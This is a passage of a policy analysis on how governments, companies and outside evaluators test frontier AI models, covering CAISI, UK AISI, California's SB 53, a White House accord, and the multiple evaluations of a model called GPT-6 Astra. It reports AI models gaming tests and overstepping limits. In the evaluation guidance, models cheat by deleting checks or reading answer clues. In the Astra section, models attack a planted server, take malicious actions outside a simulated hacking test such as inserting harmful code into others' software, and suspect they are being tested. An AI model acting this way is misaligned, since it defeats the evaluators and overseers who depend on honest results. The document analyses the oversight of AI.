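A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. These partners get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order expressly rules out using it as authority for a licensing scheme. It doesn't specify what happens if the test results are bad. Of the five layers, the order supplies a test, a threshold and somebody to check, which is more than most public instruments do. But it covers only one danger, and the public can't see the details.

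The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not released the framework by September.

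Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that classifying a benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that outside researchers can't learn where the threshold is, how officials chose it or whether they apply it consistently. Even a developer's own staff may not find out if they lack security clearance. Hiding the test tasks seems easier to defend than hiding everything about the threshold, since the government could describe in general terms what a covered model can do without publishing any exploits.

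The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different concern, that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it. If the benchmark has a flaw, no qualified outsider can catch it. The Federation proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as those at MITRE and Carnegie Mellon, whose staff can work with classified material and don't depend on AI developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision.

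### CAISI on the sidelines

CAISI's voluntary tests of frontier models have had little visible influence on the government's biggest decisions about them. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both decisions.

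In the Anthropic case, CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and officials briefed CAISI's head, Chris Fall, on what the model could do. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but according to Transformer, the outcome came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed for the models' return. Neither federal officials nor developers are legally required to follow CAISI's findings.

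The episode shows that the United States can stop a model's release without a licensing law. It did so through export controls, and no published standard specifies which results other developers would need to avoid. Following AI 800-2 in full would not help a company predict whether the government would block its model.

CAISI's work also became less visible to the public. In May, the Commerce Department removed a section on testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. In June, the administration reportedly told CAISI, which had drafted guidance on reporting test results, to stop publishing its reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

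By November it still had not resumed. CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the head of NIST was filling in as director after Fall resigned. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who said the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could shape or suppress the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president could give it more influence, which is plausible given how little it had before.

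CAISI has continued to produce guidance. In October, it joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, such as an AI agent getting around its containment controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes steps that include shutting down the behaviour, confirming containment before the agent resumes work, and notifying the government.

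### Testing without regulatory power in Britain

UK AISI doesn't have regulatory powers either, so it can't require a developer to hand over a model, set a binding capability threshold or delay a release. Yet it has been more prominent than CAISI in developers' reports. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI.

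Developers have a practical reason to cooperate with this kind of testing. If the institute finds a way around a model's safeguards before release, the developer can fix the weakness before a criminal finds it. A finding that the model is too dangerous to release would be much less welcome, and the British arrangement does not oblige a company to accept one.

The institute also has routes into government that CAISI lacks. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings inform regulators' work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. This influence depends on relationships, so a new government or a quarrel with a developer could weaken it quickly.

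The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also shaped how others test. It maintains Inspect, free software for running evaluations. The international network recommends a three-way split of questions that comes from UK AISI's elicitation protocol. As the network's coordinator in 2026, UK AISI promised to turn the members' broad agreement into detailed guidance.

### The network's guidance, step by step

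The network completed that guidance in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents it as support for third-party evaluators and expresses hope that agreement among the institutes will make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance is not binding on anyone, including the network's ten members. It assumes that the evaluator is using an existing test and covers the steps in order. The biology example can again illustrate them.

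The evaluator first writes down the purpose of the test, because comparing two models and judging the danger of one model may need different tests. They then define the ability they want to measure, such as explaining why a routine experiment failed. If that ability has several parts, such as knowing the theory and reading a photograph of a failed experiment, the evaluator should measure them separately.

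The evaluator next surveys existing tests and chooses a benchmark. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to read the questions where they can, and to check whether the models already score so highly that the benchmark can't separate them. They should also check whether the questions have leaked and whether there are enough of them. If one model can answer 30% of such questions and another 40%, an evaluator would need roughly 360 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes the two sets of answers are independent, and giving both models the same questions usually lowers the number. The 50 questions held back in the example are far too few to detect a difference of this size reliably.

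Evaluators must also decide whether to mark answers automatically. Automatic marking is cheap and consistent, but it encourages evaluators to test what is easy to mark. A multiple-choice question about a failed experiment is easier to score than a page of advice, though the advice is closer to what a novice would want.

For writing a test protocol, the network recommends three design principles based on NIST's draft AI 800-2: comparability, external validity and cost control. Marking should be the same for every model in a comparison, even where the prompts differ. The vocabulary isn't settled, though. The network uses "capability elicitation" for what AI 800-2 calls "performance optimisation".

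Evaluators who adjust prompts to draw out a model's ability should note what they changed, why, and what effect it had. They should also record every setting, including how long the model was allowed to reason, whether its safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran it. The host matters because two companies may offer the same model with different memory limits, or one may offer a compressed version that performs worse. Even with the model's randomness set to zero, its answers can vary with how the host groups requests.

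If a second model marks the answers, human experts should mark a sample of them to check whether they agree with the model. The evaluator then chooses how to combine repeated attempts. The network asks evaluators to use a method that suits the purpose and to state clearly which one they used. An evaluator could therefore follow the guidance and report either the average score of 30% or the five-attempt score of 83% from the earlier example. Stating the method is an improvement because a careful reader could tell the two scores apart, but the reader would still have no single number to compare with a threshold.

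The evaluator should label each version of the code, start with small trial runs, keep full records of what the model and the grader produced, and read some of those records. Models sometimes cheat by searching for the answers online, deleting a check they would have failed, or finding a solution file someone left behind. The evaluator should also report any signs that a model has detected the test, though a model may detect it without mentioning it.

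To catch a badly served model, the network suggests using the small exploratory set to check that results roughly match the developer's published scores. This part of its advice looks weak. The set might hold four questions, and a model with a 30% chance of answering each correctly would get all four wrong about a quarter of the time. The check could catch a completely broken setup but not a moderate loss of ability. It could also bias results, because an evaluator who looks for faults mainly when their score differs from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

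The guidance does not cover AI agents in depth, although much of the concern about hacking and loss of control is about them. The network plans to address agents next. The guidance also does not specify what an evaluator should drop when money or time runs short. A companion piece from France's evaluation institute suggests starting with the decision that the test will inform, asking which results would change that decision, and running cheap tests first to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Canada's institute argues for publishing as openly as possible, except for details such as weapons-related questions and methods of defeating safeguards.

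### China, South Korea, Japan and Singapore

China has gone further than other countries in setting numerical pass marks. In February 2024, its national cybersecurity standards committee issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which companies follow when they assess a public chatbot for registration with the authorities. The developer must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, ranging from political content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The chatbot must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

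With 1,000 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. But developers write their own question banks, so two chatbots that both score 92% may have faced tests of quite different difficulty. The 31 risks mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public, so a developer could pass without finding out whether its model can run a cyberattack.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European approach. It requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to submit the results to the science ministry, but it doesn't prescribe a protocol. The government set the cut-off at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's figure, so a model that falls between the two can be subject to the European duty but not the Korean one.

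Japan relies on guidance. Its 2025 law on promoting AI has no penalties for developers, and its AI Safety Institute publishes a guide listing ten aspects of safety to examine, including toxic output, misinformation, privacy and robustness. An evaluator can use the list to check for gaps but has to decide which results are good enough.

Singapore has concentrated on the products that businesses build with models. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, publishes a voluntary starter kit for testing these products. One lesson the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science draws from the kit is that employers who use software to screen job applicants should measure how many of the strong applicants it finds if they fear missing a good candidate, or how many of its picks are strong if they fear wasting interviews. The same software could do well on the first measure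 and badly on the second. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has since written a guide for the network on testing whole systems in realistic settings, which recommends examining how a system reached its result as well as the result itself.

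## How company standards and public rules shape each other

There are at least five ways that a developer's private testing policy can gain legal force or a public rule can come to describe what developers already do. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* suggests a good way to judge them, which is to ask whether a regulator can compare a developer's conduct with anything besides the developer's own choices.

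| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law is vague and its technical standards are late | General duties, such as "accuracy" | The developer's own definition of the duty | The regulator has no other definition to use |
| The law makes developers publish and follow a framework | The company's own policy | A promise the state can enforce | The company decides how much to promise |
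| A public code builds on company practice | Existing frameworks, reworked by outside experts | A recognised way to show compliance | Signatories still set their own thresholds |
| Developers make pledges | General promises about controls and audits | Deadlines, auditors and committees | Nobody can enforce the promises |
| Developers comment on public drafts | Industry reports and requests | Possibly an international standard | Companies may write their own habits into it |

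### When the law arrives before its technical standards

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses benefit claims or helps control a border. The developer is the company that sells the finished system, which may run on another company's model. The system must be accurate, robust and open to human oversight. The Act leaves the required level of accuracy, and how to measure it, to harmonised standards.

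The European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline for those standards. The EU has since postponed the duties themselves, to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

A technical standard can make a general legal duty easier to check, as it does in American employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities between groups, but it doesn't define a disparity. In 1978, federal agencies issued guidelines with a rule of thumb that there may be a problem if one group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose 50 of 100 men pass a hiring test and 35 of 100 women do. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the employer would need to show that the test predicts job performance. An employer, a regulator and a rejected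 applicant can all calculate this ratio, even if they disagree with the four-fifths threshold.

The agencies wrote those guidelines for paper-and-pencil tests. Just Security argues that they don't fit AI hiring tools well and that the companies running the tools now fill the gaps themselves. It expects the same to happen under the AI Act. In its example, a government agency buys software to detect fraud, and no standard specifies an acceptable rate of false accusations. The agency or its supplier therefore writes down its own, along with a procedure for reviewing flagged cases. If the software accuses innocent people, a court has to decide what the law required, and this document is the most detailed answer available. Later cases may then refer back to it.

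The first part of this argument is convincing, because courts do look at what a company wrote down. The last step is less certain, since a judge can hear other experts and decide the company's error rate was far too high, a risk that Just Security acknowledges. No court has tested the point under the high-risk rules because they don't apply yet. The postponement at least means nobody has to certify a system against a missing standard in 2026. But it also gives companies more time to build products around their own definitions, which may make it harder for the standards bodies to ask for something different later.

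A published standard would not be enough by itself either. The Dutch tax authority, using a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused about 26,000 families of benefit fraud, many of them with immigrant backgrounds. Just Security points out that there was no published error rate to force a correction. Such a rate would have helped only if someone outside the authority had also counted the errors.

The standards are late partly because writing them requires people who understand both engineering and law. One article of the Act requires human oversight and another requires accuracy, but the most accurate system may be one that people can't effectively oversee. An engineer can measure that trade-off, but deciding how much accuracy to give up for oversight is partly a legal and political choice. Just Security recommends that lawyers and engineers draft such provisions together, but concedes that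 this would not fix the standards bodies' lack of money or stop industry members from pushing for loose wording.

### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a company's own policy legally binding. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and comply with a framework that describes their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside evaluators, protection against theft of unreleased models, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

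A covered company can therefore no longer leave those subjects out, as many frameworks did when Stelling and colleagues scored them in 2025. But SB 53 sets no minimum for what the company must promise, so a sentence saying that the company consults outside evaluators "where appropriate" might well be enough to comply.

Suppose the developer from the earlier biology example publishes its 50% threshold, its model scores 55%, and it releases the model without the extra safeguards. California's attorney general can sue. But if the developer's framework doesn't specify how to count repeated attempts, the developer could choose a counting rule that keeps the score below 50%. It could also raise the threshold to 60%, as long as it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

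Legal liability therefore gives companies a reason to write vaguely, in addition to the commercial reasons they already had to avoid precise thresholds. If a developer promises that its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, it breaks that promise when they stop only 98%, but it is much harder to show that a developer has broken a promise of "strong" filters.

A developer with a separate compliance framework, as Anthropic has, can also announce a goal in its main policy but leave it out of the binding framework, so that the goal doesn't become a legal duty. However, SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, including statements outside the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

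California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, equal to 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered and far below the EU's maximum. Publicity and the law's whistleblower protections probably matter more than the fine. An employee who sees the company skip a test can compare its conduct with its published promise, and journalists can compare successive versions of that promise.

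New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to follow California's law more closely and now has much the same design. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. A developer should be able to use largely the same framework in both states, which avoids one kind of fragmentation, but two developers can still publish very different frameworks and both comply.

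Illinois has added a requirement for safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An auditor can find that a company has ignored its own policy, but needs an outside standard to judge whether that policy was strict enough.

### What signing the EU code does

The EU Code of Practice also builds on company frameworks. It requires each signatory to write a "Safety and Security Framework" much like developers' own. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from about 1,000 participants and separate workshops for developers. The code commits every signatory, with exceptions, to practices that only some companies had adopted, such as bringing in outside evaluators.

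Signing the code of practice has a fairly limited formal effect. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Unlike a harmonised standard, the code creates no legal presumption of compliance that a regulator would have to overcome. Under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory could in principle keep every commitment and still breach Article 55.

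The practical benefits of signing the code are larger. The European Commission has said in its guidelines that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, so signatories know roughly what they will have to prove. A developer that hasn't signed can expect more requests for information. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine. Even so, in July 2025 Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

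Building on company practice can improve public rules. Gardhouse and colleagues studied how the EU's rules apply to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They found that the Act contains relatively little about people misusing agents, while the code requires extensive precautions. The code's drafters could use several years of experience with frontier models that the Commission did not have when it proposed the Act in 2021.

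Gardhouse and colleagues also worry that developers' discretion and their role in setting standards could weaken the limits on agents. Signatories have considerable discretion because they choose their own risk tiers. The duty to test according to the state of the art is also partly circular. Much of the most advanced testing takes place inside the leading companies, so the Commission has to look at their practices to decide what to require of them. If all of them halved the time they spent on testing, a regulator that relied on common practice might lower its expectations too. The AI Office can avoid this by drawing on its own experts and on public institutes, but it has to develop a view of good testing that doesn't depend on the companies.

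### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding". It isn't legally binding, and National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

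The accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to access computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

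At first there were no deadlines. The companies agreed some with the administration on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

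The companies have not agreed on a deadline for the auditors to finish. They are due to hire the auditors a month before they must settle the minimum standards for the controls the auditors will check. Auditors hired that early could help improve the standards, but might then have to judge rules they helped write.

Under the accord, the company decides what its controls are intended to do, and the auditor assesses whether they operate as intended. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks it against the needs of its intended use. Suppose a company specifies that its monitoring should flag 60% of attempts by a model to break out of a test environment. An auditor could verify that it does and report success. Validation would also involve judging whether missing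 the other 40% is acceptable, and the accord doesn't clearly require anyone outside the company to make that judgment.

The accord also leaves the company to choose and pay its auditor. National Law Review lists several matters that the accord doesn't settle, including auditors' qualifications, independence and methods, and whether the results are published. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company with access like that of employees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. A standard for auditors would normally settle whether such a relationship is allowed, and the two companies' press releases didn't address it. The relationship doesn't show that Accenture's evaluators will be lenient.

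According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the accord's four commitments don't appear to go much further than what frontier developers had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had both recently announced plans for embedded evaluators. The Center thinks the sentence in which the companies agree to meet regularly to establish safety standards could matter more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had wanted companies to coordinate the pace of development, but said the government would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver. If the sentence in effect works as that waiver, it could be the most important part of the accord.

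Crowell & Moring warn instead that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Their caution seems better founded because a voluntary document can't change antitrust law and private plaintiffs had already sued over an alleged agreement to slow down AI. Still, it would look odd for a government to sign the accord and then prosecute companies for holding the meetings.

The signatories accept that it may make sense "over time" to turn the four steps into law. Pledges can help bring about legislation by getting companies used to a requirement, and Crowell & Moring find many of the accord's principles in the proposed FRONTIER Act. Pledges can also take the place of legislation. The Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023, and three years later the White House was again asking for pledges.

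### Developers' comments on public drafts

The NIST document that separates verification from validation is an outline for a future standard, and it shows how developers can influence public standards before they exist. NIST announced its "zero drafts" project in March 2025 to speed up the creation of standards. It collects suggestions, publishes an outline, and then writes a preliminary text that anyone may comment on. NIST sends this text to the private-sector committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If that committee proposes the draft and the international subcommittee accepts it, members negotiate the final version by consensus. At that stage, NIST has no more influence than any other contributor to a national delegation.

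The Frontier Model Forum (2025) sent NIST its comments on 12 September, the deadline for suggestions on the outline. It mainly asked for an appendix with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI. The reasoning is sound because nobody can write a complete list of what to test for a model that answers questions on almost any subject. Developers can do this fairly easily for a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, since it has one kind of input and a narrow range of outputs.

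The Forum pointed to its own four technical reports as material for that guidance. The reports describe how its members set thresholds, test capabilities, apply safeguards and use third-party assessments. The Forum also asked NIST to recommend involving experts in fields such as virology, and to distinguish between testing a model and testing a finished product with safeguards added.

If NIST and the international committee accepted these requests, the Forum's members could later cite an international standard based on the Forum's own reports, which document what the members were already doing. They could cite it under SB 53, which requires a developer to describe how it incorporates international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. Each step would be legitimate, and the practices might be good ones, but a reader who saw the same practice in a company framework,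 an industry report and an international standard could wrongly conclude that three independent sources supported it.

One of the Forum's requests shows why wider scrutiny would be useful. The Forum wants the standard to cover marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. This is reasonable, since a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger, but the result depends heavily on which tools the model is compared with. If they include competitors' latest models, each company can conclude that its own model adds almost nothing. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a fixed date for the comparison, but the Forum doesn't propose one in its letter.

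A letter also doesn't prove that the Forum influenced NIST. NIST planned a general framework and considered the field too unsettled for detailed technical rules, so it had a reason to resist the Forum's request for detailed guidance. Submissions are public, so anyone can compare them with the final text, but the accord gives outsiders no similar way to follow the companies' meetings on standards. Still, commenting takes time and expertise. The Forum could draw on its member companies' technical staff and a finished series of reports, while a patients' group or a small university team may not be able to comment at all.

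### The authority of a standard, and who has earned it

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that companies' evaluations gain authority by being treated like standards. They use NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. In other industries, people typically agree on a standard first and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it. For example, a car maker runs a crash test against a limit that somebody else has set. In AI, companies often publish the evaluation first, and readers treat it as if it were based on an agreed standard.

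One consequence is that companies can choose favourable tests. Abdu and Jacobs are even more concerned that political choices, such as which harms count and whose safety matters, can look technical. If a company's test appears to settle those questions, its engineers seem to be the experts on child safety or elections as well as on AI. OpenAI, for instance, has described its work on child safety as creating "industry-wide standards".

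Their evidence is mainly the language of company statements, testimony and policy documents. It shows that people describe evaluations as standards, but not how often the comparison persuades legislators. Some of their readings are also debatable. Abdu and Jacobs quote Senate testimony in which Amodei said that AI testing was much less developed than testing for aeroplanes and cars, and they take it as an argument for delaying regulation. In the same passage, however, he asked for money for measurement research so that a testing and auditing regime would work, which is at least as much an argument for regulation as against it.

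Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, take a much more favourable view of private standards. They compare private standards with regulation as it works in practice, without asking whether either is ideal. A mistake in a binding rule is damaging because every company has to follow it. The US government's "Clipper Chip", a scheme that would have let police read encrypted messages, failed after a researcher found serious flaws. Private standards have to compete for users, and the winner can be hard to predict. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed.

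Mueller and Yoo argue that companies have several reasons not to ignore a voluntary standard or choose a weak one. Weak standards may provoke the government into regulating. After an accident, a court may treat compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care. And if academics and civil society groups agreed on a stricter standard than the one companies wrote, companies that chose the lenient one would risk a public backlash.

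These arguments are about voluntary consensus standards developed through an open process. Mueller and Yoo distinguish such standards from a product that one firm designs alone and that becomes standard through universal use, such as Nvidia's CUDA software. A frontier safety framework is even further from what they defend. Anthropic wrote its threshold for novel weapons and applies it to its own models. Other interested groups had no vote on it, and it didn't have to win users from a rival standard. Trusting the process that produced Wi-Fi therefore gives a legislator no reason to trust the "minimum internal standards" that each signatory of the accord is writing for itself.

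The Frontier Model Forum falls somewhere in between. Mueller and Yoo include it among the new bodies working on AI standards. Its members have to agree with one another, which rules out some purely self-serving positions. But Abdu and Jacobs observe that since the 1980s, groups of companies have produced standards faster by leaving out other interested parties. It is therefore better for the Forum to send its reports through NIST and the international committees, where outsiders can object, than for its members to settle the same questions privately.

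The two pairs of scholars disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Abdu and Jacobs think properly made standards should be part of AI governance, while Mueller and Yoo accept that industry can capture the standards-setting process and that governments should enforce the commitments companies make. They mainly disagree about how far companies will adopt good standards voluntarily.

For now, the sceptics have the better case on safety testing. A company that adopts Wi-Fi gains at once because its devices work with everyone else's, but adopting a stricter test for dangerous capabilities mainly brings costs and possible delays. Mueller and Yoo admit that standards against algorithmic bias have a similar problem. Their answer about public backlash works only if the public can compare a company's choice with a stricter open standard, and no consensus standard yet sets thresholds for a model's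 ability to help with biological weapons or run cyberattacks.

SB 53 already gives government part of the role that Mueller and Yoo propose, because it has government enforce what companies promise. It would come closer to their model if it required those promises to meet a consensus standard. A developer now only has to describe how it incorporates such standards, and it can truthfully say that few exist.

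## Repeated testing and the shortage of evaluators

When developers, governments and outside evaluators each follow their own standards, several of them can end up testing the same model for the same danger. This may waste the time of scarce evaluators, or it may catch a mistake that a single team would have missed. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a good case because OpenAI considers it dangerous enough to need strong safeguards for both biology and hacking.

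### Who tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains results from the company's own staff and from several outside organisations, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities.

| Tester | What it tested | Overlap with other testers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (biology) | Laboratory troubleshooting, and predicting how viruses and proteins behave | Ran the same 322 virology questions as SecureBio |
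| SecureBio | Biology knowledge, longer tasks for AI agents, and refusal of dangerous requests | Ran the same 322 virology questions as OpenAI |
| OpenAI (cyber) | Public and internal hacking benchmarks, and long attempts to break into a browser and an operating system | Same danger as Irregular, mostly different tasks |
| Irregular | Three sets of hacking challenges | Same danger as OpenAI, mostly different tasks |
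| Four private red-teaming organisations | Ways past Astra's safeguards | All four attacked the same safeguards |
| UK AISI | Whether Astra attacks forbidden targets during a simulated hacking test | Same question as one of OpenAI's tests, different design |

The outside organisations mostly ran tests of their own design, so there was less duplication than one might expect from the number of testers. The clearest exception is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which both OpenAI and SecureBio ran. Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Virology experts averaged 22.1% on the test.

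OpenAI's score for Astra was 55.78% and SecureBio's was 57.8%, but OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers, while SecureBio left refused questions out. OpenAI also published a score of 63.11% that counts refusals as correct, which implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. Leaving those out would raise OpenAI's score to about 60%, roughly 2 points above SecureBio's. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of the model, which may explain some of the difference. The gap hardly matters here, because every version of the score is far above the 31% that OpenAI uses as its warning level.

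### When a second test helps

A Frontier Model Forum report on third-party assessments (2025) lists confirming a developer's claims and adding "methodological independence" as separate benefits. The two call for opposite designs, because an outsider who wants to confirm a score should copy the developer's test as closely as possible, while one who wants to find out whether the test was any good should build a different one.

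Repeating a test exactly can catch mistakes in how a developer ran it. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks because it had misconfigured the original runs. A second team with its own setup would probably have got different scores and asked why.

Teams that run the same test are all exposed to its faults. OpenAI retired a test in which the model had to find the one protein in each group of five that would bind to a target. The model wasn't told that only one would bind, but some intermediate versions worked it out from the name of a variable in the test's software. Any other team using the same software would have left the same clue. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark, but OpenAI suspects that the model partly remembered old vulnerabilities. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different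 published one that it recalled. Three teams could run ExploitBench and all report the same inflated score. OpenAI got better evidence by building a new version from vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

Suppose a model has a dangerous ability and each test has a 0.3 probability of missing it. If three tests fail independently, the probability that all of them miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. If they share a flaw and always fail together, the probability stays at 0.3, and the second and third tests add no protection.

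Real tests probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability of a flaw that makes all three tests miss the danger, and that they otherwise fail independently, with each test still missing it 30% of the time overall. The probability that all three miss it is then about 0.11, four times as high as for fully independent tests. Adding more tests with the same potential flaw can never bring it below 0.1. The calculation also assumes that someone acts even if only one of the three tests detects the danger. If the developer can dismiss a single positive result, extra tests help much less.

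SecureBio's virology test could become a shared weak point of this kind. SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several leading developers, and a consortium that includes SecureBio is due to build the virology test into the European Commission's assessments. A developer, SecureBio and the Commission could each report a virology score, and a reader might count the scores as three separate pieces of evidence. But SecureBio's report on the earlier model GPT-5.5 explains that the test deliberately leaves out overtly hazardous material, so none of the three scores would show how well a model handles it. SecureBio partly covers this gap with a separate test on dangerous human pathogens. Sharing a good test also saves money and makes models easier to compare, so it would be a mistake to give every evaluator its own virology questions just for variety.

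Testers can also judge results by the same criteria. None of the four private organisations found a way past Astra's safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. That is reassuring, but if the criteria omit some dangerous kind of jailbreak, all four could have found one and it would not have counted. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that donors and job changes tie many evaluators to the AI industry, which could lead them to overlook the same things.

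The most useful repeated tests of Astra examined the same question in different ways. OpenAI gave the model extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a vulnerable server nearby to see whether it would cheat by breaking into the server. Astra never did, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs. UK AISI simulated hacking tests in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the test, such as trying to slip harmful code into another group's open-source software. The count fell to 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly.

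Astra often suspected that UK AISI's environment was simulated, so it might behave better in a real environment. Even so, a reader who saw only OpenAI's result of zero would have too favourable a picture of the model.

In another case, the developer's own test found more than Irregular's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from 34 for its predecessor, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, one with all its protections switched on. OpenAI's security experts did see one, after giving Astra a browser's source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold depends on hardened targets, so someone with only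 Irregular's results could reasonably have put Astra below it.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to bring in several evaluation organisations across the main risk areas. It also asks that evaluators be free to publish where they disagree with one another and with company staff. This is sensible given what happened with Astra, but it requires more evaluators and more of their time.

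### Few testers and little time

Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Not all of them can test a model for biology or hacking. Demand is about to rise because the companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by 31 December.

Public institutes add some capacity, but their resources differ widely. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. UK AISI has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding, which implies a little under $90 million. One bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules currently allow. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects this would let CAISI do roughly what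 it does now, slightly better and slightly more often. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million.

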